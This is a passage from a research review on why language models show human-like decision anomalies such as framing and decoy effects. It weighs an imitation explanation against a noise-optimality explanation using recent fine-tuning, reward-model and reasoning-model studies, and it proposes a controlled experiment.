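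A plausible reason for the distortion is that a small network has limited precision to divide among many numbers, and it improves its predictions most by separating the ones that occur often. This resembles the efficient coding that may explain some human anomalies. However, Arithmetic-GPT was trained to predict sums correctly rather than to make good choices, so its results aren't evidence that a model learned an anomaly because the anomaly increased its payoff.

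The results also do not suggest that arithmetic errors made the model human-like. On equations with realistic numbers, the model trained on realistic numbers gave the correct answer an average probability of 97.8 percent, compared with 93.4 percent for the model trained on evenly spread numbers. The more accurate model also predicted people's choices slightly better. Shrinking the model to 30,000 parameters reduced its fit to risky choices from 57.7 to 30.6 percent, but reducing the training set from a million equations to 10,000 made no difference.

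### Predicting a choice and making one

A regression predicted human choices by weighting 960 numbers taken from Arithmetic-GPT, and it learned the weights from human choices. Arithmetic-GPT itself made no choices. A model's internal numbers can contain the information needed to predict human choices without leading the model to choose as people do.

When Llama 3 70B chose between the gambles itself in Zhu and colleagues' study, its probabilities explained only 14.2 percent of the variation in people's risky choices. A regression on the model's internal numbers for the same descriptions explained 66.2 percent, although that figure comes from the problems used to fit the regression. Most of the information the regression used had little influence on Llama's choices.

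If Arithmetic-GPT were used to choose between gambles, its choices might look quite rational. The natural method would be to have it complete the calculation for each gamble, then take the gamble with the larger answer. Its answers are nearly always right for numbers like those in its training, so it would nearly always pick the higher expected value, and the distortions in its internal scale would hardly affect its choices. The experiment therefore shows that human-like representations can arise without copying, but whether human-like choices can arise the same way in a language model remains open.

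An experiment with ordinary text could address this directly. Researchers could pretrain several copies of one small model, some on text without descriptions of choice experiments and others on text without passages in which people explain their own decisions. They would then tune all the copies identically and compare their choices. If framing effects disappeared in only one group, that would show that the kind of text left out of its training data had caused them. Each version would need several seeds, given how much the seed alone changed the OLMo models. Itzhak and colleagues also suggest measuring biases repeatedly during pretraining and tracing them to individual training examples, which developers could then remove.

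### Fine-tuning on coherent choices

Changing the fine-tuning examples takes much less compute than changing the pretraining data. Researchers can then test whether incoherence also disappears on new problems, as the imitation hypothesis predicts, or returns, as the noise-optimality hypothesis predicts. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, using three small models from Google's Gemma 4 family and three from the Qwen3.5 family.

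In one of their problems, a student has failed every course so far, and the model decides whether to offer academic support. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000. Support is the better choice if the probability of dropping out is at least

100 / (100 + 1,000) = 9.1%

The model first estimated this probability from the facts alone. Then, in a fresh prompt that also gave the costs, it estimated the probability again and made a choice. It could be incoherent by choosing against the probability it had just stated, or by changing its estimate when only the costs had been added. Yamin and colleagues wrote each problem in eight ways, for instance as an insurance decision, a bet or a trade.

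Yamin and colleagues then trained the models to repeat their original estimate and take the action that followed from it. The training did not use the true outcomes. To test whether it generalized, they left out five subjects entirely and held back two of the eight wordings at a time.

Before training, models that answered without writing out their reasoning contradicted their own stated probability in a quarter to a half of their decisions. Training reduced these contradictions in every model. It worked about as well on new subjects, where five of the six models had error rates within 3 percentage points of their rates on familiar ones. It worked less well on new kinds of wording, where error rates ranged from 16 to 43 percent. For example, models that had trained on neither bets nor trades did worse on both.

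Shifts in the estimates followed the opposite pattern. Yamin and colleagues had to separate these shifts from random sampling variation. If a model's single estimates scatter by 10 points, a new estimate will differ from the mean of five earlier ones by about 8.7 points on average, even when the costs have no effect. After removing this variation, they found that mentioning the costs moved the untrained models' estimates by 16 to 24 points and the trained models' by 2 to 12. New wordings added at most 2 points to the shift, but new subjects doubled or tripled it.

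The improvement on new subjects fits the imitation explanation, because the models seem to have learned a habit rather than a list of answers. Noise optimality can explain why some incoherence returned on new problems, but not why new wordings made choices worse while new subjects made estimates worse. Perhaps the models learned to find the costs in particular kinds of sentence and to estimate probabilities for particular kinds of case. Models trained to write out their reasoning also had trouble with unfamiliar kinds of wording, and three of the six made more errors on them than they had before training, when they were simply asked to reason.

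Limited computation may matter too. Yamin and colleagues also left out one or both costs in half of the problems and trained models to notice the omissions. Models that wrote out their reasoning while both checking for missing costs and choosing chose wrongly in 9 to 50 percent of the complete problems. Models trained only to choose did so in 2 to 18 percent of the problems that a separate checking model passed on to them.

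The experiment can't show whether coherence made the models' decisions worse, as noise optimality predicts, because Yamin and colleagues compared each model's choices only with its own beliefs. A model's choices could fit its probability estimate perfectly even if that estimate was badly wrong. Since the cases came from data sets that record what happened, researchers could compare how well the models' decisions turned out before and after training. The measures count errors in either direction alike, so researchers would also need to know whether the original errors resembled people's.

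In a narrower experiment, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to choose between investments as if it valued each one at its expected return minus β times a measure of its risk. One version had a target β of 0.0001, which makes it nearly indifferent to risk, and the other had a target of 0.0045. On new sets of investments, the two versions behaved as if β were 0.000087 and 0.00456, close to the targets.

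Both versions also almost stopped favoring an option because of its position. Their scores rose from 0.836 to about 0.99 on an index where 1 means that the model treats identical options alike. Training toward a single coherent utility function made the cautious version more susceptible to a clearly worse third option and the nearly risk-neutral version slightly less so. On an index where 1 means that adding such an option has no effect, the original model scored 0.920, the cautious version 0.800 and the nearly risk-neutral version 0.948. Neither imitation nor noise optimality obviously explains why this effect should depend on the attitude to risk that the researchers chose.

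## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The effect of reinforcement learning on an anomaly depends on where the reward comes from. If human raters are subject to a framing effect, their ratings can favor answers that show it, while rewards for correct math answers may have no effect on choices that aren't math problems.

### What a reward model inherits

A reward model learns from people's ratings how to score answers, but it starts out as a language model, so its scores can reflect that model as well as the raters. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten leading reward models, each built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded each model's score for every token in its vocabulary. The Llama-based models ranked words about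 individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and words about relationships, such as "love", lower.

The pretrained backbones of the two families differed in the same way. To see whether human ratings would remove this gap, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma, using identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even that many didn't close the gap between a Qwen reward model and the other two.

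A reward model might inherit a framing effect in the same way as a preference for freedom over love, though that preference isn't incoherent. Suppose a backbone matches Tversky and Kahneman's students, choosing the certain option 72 percent of the time when outcomes are described as lives saved and 22 percent when they are described as deaths. The raters have no preference in either version, but the reward model retains a fifth of the backbone's leaning, measured in log-odds. If β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is 1, reinforcement learning would change the rates to about 76 and 18 percent. The gap would widen from 50 to 58 points even though no rater showed a framing effect.

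An anomaly that grows during training on ratings therefore need not come from the raters, which complicates Bini and colleagues' conjecture that human ratings make models' preferences more human-like. It need not come from human text either, since Llama and Gemma differ in design as well as training data.

### Testing one model after every stage

The Allen Institute for AI released versions of its OLMo 3 models from every stage of training, so researchers can see what each stage adds. The models first go through pretraining and instruction tuning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains them on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

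Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, gave the 7-billion-parameter versions 4,442 requests such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", 30 times each. They then put each request into 30 everyday scenarios, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They counted a model as biased on a request if it gave one answer in more than 65 percent of its direct replies. They called the bias deep if the model usually gave the same answer in the scenarios, and shallow if it didn't. After instruction tuning, the model had a deep bias toward the monarch butterfly, which it chose every time when asked directly and in 93 percent of the scenarios. It had a shallow bias toward 42 as a random number, which it chose in 73 percent of direct replies but 13 percent of the scenarios.

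The pretrained model was biased on 17.8 percent of requests. The share rose to 35.8 percent after instruction tuning, 46.2 percent after DPO and 51.5 percent after the last stage. Over the whole process, shallow biases grew from 8.0 to 38.9 percent of requests, while deep biases grew only from 9.8 to 12.6 percent.

Part of this growth reflects less varied answers. When a model spreads its answers widely, no answer stands out, so the model can't count as biased. Measuring shallow biases as a share of all biases corrects for this. That share was 45 percent after pretraining, 70 percent after instruction tuning and 76 percent at the end, so most of the increase came before the model trained on preferences or rewards. A shallow bias isn't necessarily incoherent, because a butterfly that suits an invitation may be a poor random choice.

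*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) is more informative about preference training. It tested larger OLMo models for a bias toward harmless options. In the chat version, the bias changed little during instruction tuning and then jumped during DPO. The reasoning version went through the same stages without developing the bias. The chat version's DPO data ranked replies to users, while the reasoning version's data contrasted a strong reasoner's work with a weak one's. The subject of the preferences seems to have mattered more than the training method.

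Neither OLMo study measured framing effects or anchoring, so they can't show whether preference training creates those anomalies or removes them.

### Reducing framing effects without training

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, changed the decisions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters by rewording problems, without changing any of the parameters. They first gave each model a choice between two options in moral dilemmas, medical emergencies, court cases and conflicts between social roles. They then reworded each problem to favor the option the model had not chosen. Some versions emphasized particular values, for example by describing a post with a harmful ideology as "a contested idea raising an open debate". Others made the consequences seem sooner or more vivid. The rewording reversed 28.6 percent of Llama's decisions, 21.9 percent of Mistral's and 32.3 percent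 of Qwen's.

Their remedy has three parts:

- An instruction tells the model to set aside urgency and vividness and rely on its core values.
- About two-thirds of the way through the model's layers, software adds a direction to the hidden state. Hwang and colleagues obtained the direction by asking the model what values guide its decisions.
- The software then removes the four directions in which the hidden state shifted most when they changed the wording about time or vividness.

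With all three, reversals fell to 13.2 percent for Llama, 18.2 percent for Mistral and 21.1 percent for Qwen.

Some of that improvement is probably general stability, not resistance to framing, because ordinary paraphrases with no intended slant also reversed decisions. Llama's reversal rate was 39.9 percent when problems were reworded to emphasize values and 18.0 percent when they were paraphrased. The remedy lowered the first figure to 12.8 percent, below the paraphrase rate. The reversal rate also doesn't measure whether the steadier decisions were better, and the imitation and noise-optimality explanations differ on that point.

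Hwang and colleagues also injected random noise into the models, which raised the overall reversal rate to about 36 percent in all three. This result is consistent with both explanations, because the models were not trained further for reward under the noise.

The models reversed their choices more often when asked to give a rationale first. Qwen's reversal rate rose from 32.3 to 58.3 percent, above the 50 percent expected from two unrelated coin flips. Hwang and colleagues note that such prompts often shift the models' answers to the original problems too, so framing may not explain the whole increase. These were also ordinary models told to explain themselves, whereas developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering, mostly by rewarding correct results.

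### Reasoning models and gambles

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared how 20 models choose between gambles and found two distinct groups. The leading reasoning models' choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an ideal chooser who always takes the higher expected payoff, while the correlations for the leading conversational models were below 0.5. The order of the options strongly influenced the conversational models but hardly affected the reasoning models.

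Training seems to explain much of the difference. The version of Qwen2.5-7B trained for mathematical reasoning was far closer to the ideal chooser than the conversational version. Ge and colleagues saw the same pattern in pairs of Qwen3-30B and OLMo-3-7B models.

Ge and colleagues' finding that gain and loss wording affected only the conversational models is weaker evidence about framing effects than it sounds. Their formula counts a model as consistent if it picks an option for gains as often as it rejects that option for losses, which makes sense only if the amounts change from gains to losses. Winning $100 and losing $100 are different outcomes, whereas the two versions of the epidemic problem describe the same outcomes. Someone who played safe with gains and gambled with losses, as people usually do, would count as consistent. That may be why people scored as less sensitive to framing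 than conversational models did, which surprised Ge and colleagues.

The experiment shows that reasoning models choose well when one gamble pays more and the model can calculate which. Imitation predicts that a copied anomaly will fade when it reduces reward, if what a model learns from math carries over to gambles. Noise optimality predicts the same if written calculations reduce the model's noise.

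### Bias and the amount of reasoning

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested decisions that don't reduce to a calculation. It used 30 short management problems, five for each of six biases, including anchoring, framing and loss aversion. Each problem had a neutral version and a version designed to trigger the bias, and the model answered on a scale of 7 or 11 options. The bias score is the shift in the average answer between the two versions, divided by the length of the scale. It is positive when the shift is in the usual human direction and negative when it is in the opposite direction.

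Kraishan compared reasoning and non-reasoning models in four families, using 12,350 responses. The average bias, regardless of direction, was 0.031 larger with reasoning (95 percent interval −0.010 to 0.074), a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.157). The non-reasoning models' average bias was about 0.26, so the interval suggests that reasoning is unlikely to have reduced it by more than about 4 percent.

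Kraishan tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning on and off, so those two comparisons don't measure the effect of training. The other two comparisons are between models with different training. DeepSeek-R1's average bias was 0.026 higher than DeepSeek-V3's, and the Qwen3 reasoning version's average was 0.015 higher than the ordinary version's, but neither difference was reliable.

Kraishan also tested whether bias fell as models reasoned for longer. The token limits set in the requests often had little effect, so the test relied on counts of the tokens each model actually used. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens whether the limit was 1,024 or 8,192, and DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the 1,024-token limit in 79 percent of its responses. Claude's use rose with the limit, from none to an average of 620 tokens. None of the four models became reliably less biased as it used more tokens. The longest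 reasoning averaged about 3,400 tokens per problem, so much longer reasoning might still have an effect.

The results varied across the six biases. All seven models showed anchoring in the human direction, with an average score of 0.163. Framing averaged −0.336, so the wording pushed answers in the opposite direction from people's. Neither explanation easily accounts for this reversal or for Jev's reversed framing effect. Kraishan suggests that preference training may have overcorrected the models, but did not test this.

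Loss aversion had the most extreme score, −0.586, but this score may count good choices as bias. Kraishan treats any shift between the two versions of a problem as bias because both are supposed to contain the same relevant information. But Kraishan also says that a chooser who simply maximized expected value would produce the reversed loss-aversion scores. If the versions were equivalent, that chooser would answer both alike and score zero. The loss-aversion problems contribute about a third of the average, and if reasoning improved a model's choices on them, the model would look more biased.

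Telling models to restate every number in the prompt before answering did slightly better than longer reasoning. It reduced anchoring on all five anchoring problems, though only by 0.015 on average (p = 0.057).

### Adapting the method to the problem

A model might use its reasoning sensibly even if the reasoning doesn't remove bias. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) gave models a logic puzzle with 3 to 16 variables, two of which determined the result by a known rule. The model saw the results of several trials and had to identify the pair. It could check each possible pair against all the trials, or go through the trials one at a time and rule out the pairs that didn't fit. The number of possible pairs rises from 3 with 3 variables to 120 with 16.

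DeepSeek and Qwen models mostly checked pairs when there were few variables and shifted toward elimination as the number grew. They shifted less, or not at all, when the rule required exactly one of the two variables to be true. A single trial rules out fewer pairs in that case, so elimination is less useful. Hu and colleagues conclude that models learn to use limited computation efficiently even when training doesn't reward them for saving it.

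This is encouraging for noise optimality, which also requires a policy suited to the system's limits. But Hu and colleagues varied the puzzles, not the models' limits, so they didn't test whether the policy changes when the limits do, as it should if it adapts to them. They also didn't show that the models chose the best method for each puzzle, and the models may have learned from textbooks when to use elimination. The conversational versions shifted methods too, so the shift didn't require extra training for reasoning.

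That training did improve accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 was almost always right, while DeepSeek-V3 got worse on the harder rules as the number of variables grew. When V3 had to answer immediately, its accuracy quickly fell to near chance. Longer reasoning clearly helped with these puzzles, which have checkable answers, but not with Kraishan's management problems.

### Why the lack of a decline is ambiguous

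Neither explanation predicts that training on math and code will remove a framing effect from management decisions. Reinforcement learning changes the relative odds of two answers only if they earn different rewards, and training on algebra does not penalize a model for favoring one staffing plan when the prompt mentions jobs saved and another when it mentions jobs lost. The framing effect can therefore survive if the model copied it from people, and also if it is a response to noise, because practice at algebra may not make the model's judgments about staffing any less noisy.

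A model can also show an anomaly that it has the skill to avoid. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found framing effects in GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 when the choices were presented in stories. When the same kind of choice was presented as a math problem, both models calculated that the options were equal and said they were indifferent every time. GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, so the math format removed the effect without special training in reasoning.

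A better test would reward models for the results of choices in stories. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) did part of this with Qwen2.5-7B, but rewarded the model for predicting people's choices. The model read a pair of gambles, wrote out its reasoning and estimated what share of people chose each one. Closer estimates earned higher rewards. After training, its estimates were typically off by about 12 points, and its reasoning referred more often to psychological factors and cognitive biases. When the human data were replaced with choices that maximized expected value, the reasoning changed to match. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a model to reproduce human anomalies by rewarding it for doing so. This does not show whether rewarding only good outcomes would also produce them.

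### A two-by-two experiment

An agent that learned only from reward, without human data, could show that noise is enough to produce an anomaly. Chen and colleagues trained the closest example, an agent that developed a decoy effect. However, it was not a language model, and their result does not cover preference cycles.

A fuller experiment would train four groups of small language models with the same architecture. Two groups would start with pretraining on ordinary human text, and two would start from random parameters. Within each pair, one group would train with random noise added to its hidden states and the other without. All four groups would then choose between options and receive the value of the chosen option as a reward. The problems would have to use a simple code of numbers and symbols, because a model that starts from random parameters can't read English.

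The noise should enter after the model has read the options but before it chooses. The researchers would also have to limit the size of the hidden states. Otherwise the model could overcome the noise by amplifying its signals, and it would gain nothing from selective integration, the policy of discounting whichever option is behind. Finally, the anomaly should reduce the reward on some training problems, so that training can weaken the anomaly if the model only copied it.

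| Starting point | Added noise | Imitation expects | Noise optimality expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | No | A human-like anomaly that fades where it costs reward | Little anomaly, apart from what the model's own noise justifies |
| Human text | Yes | The same anomaly, no stronger because of the noise | An anomaly that grows until it suits the noise |
| Random parameters | No | No anomaly | Little or no anomaly |
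| Random parameters | Yes | More random errors but no systematic anomaly | An anomaly about as strong as in the noisy models that read human text |

Suppose a decoy changed 10 percent of choices in both groups that started from human text and none in the other two. That would favor imitation. If it instead changed 12 percent in both noisy groups and none in the other two, that would favor an optimal response to noise. If both causes contributed, the effect might be 10 percent with human text alone, 12 percent with noise alone and 22 percent with both.

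No existing experiment fills any of these cells for language models. Chen and colleagues' agent covers the last row, but it is a much simpler system. Arithmetic-GPT was trained from random parameters without added noise, but it learned to complete sums and never made choices for reward. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 come closest to the first row, though developers rewarded them mainly for math and code. Hwang and colleagues added noise to models that had learned from human text, but they didn't train the models further, which is the most important step in the second row.

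Even a clear anomaly in the noisy groups could be a side effect of the noise. The researchers should remove the anomaly and measure how much reward the model loses. They could find the directions in the hidden state that carry the anomaly and delete them, much as Hwang and colleagues did with wording. Deleting any directions might damage the model, so they should also delete the same number of randomly chosen directions from a second copy for comparison.

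The settings that Tsetsos and colleagues used in their simulations suggest how large a difference to look for. With those settings, removing a discount of 0.5 would lower accuracy by about 9 points for a chooser with strong late noise and raise it by about 3 points for a chooser without late noise. With 1,000 test choices before and after the removal, the standard error of the change would be less than 2 points, so a 9-point loss would be easy to detect. Detecting a 3-point gain would take several thousand choices. Each group would also need several training runs with different random seeds.
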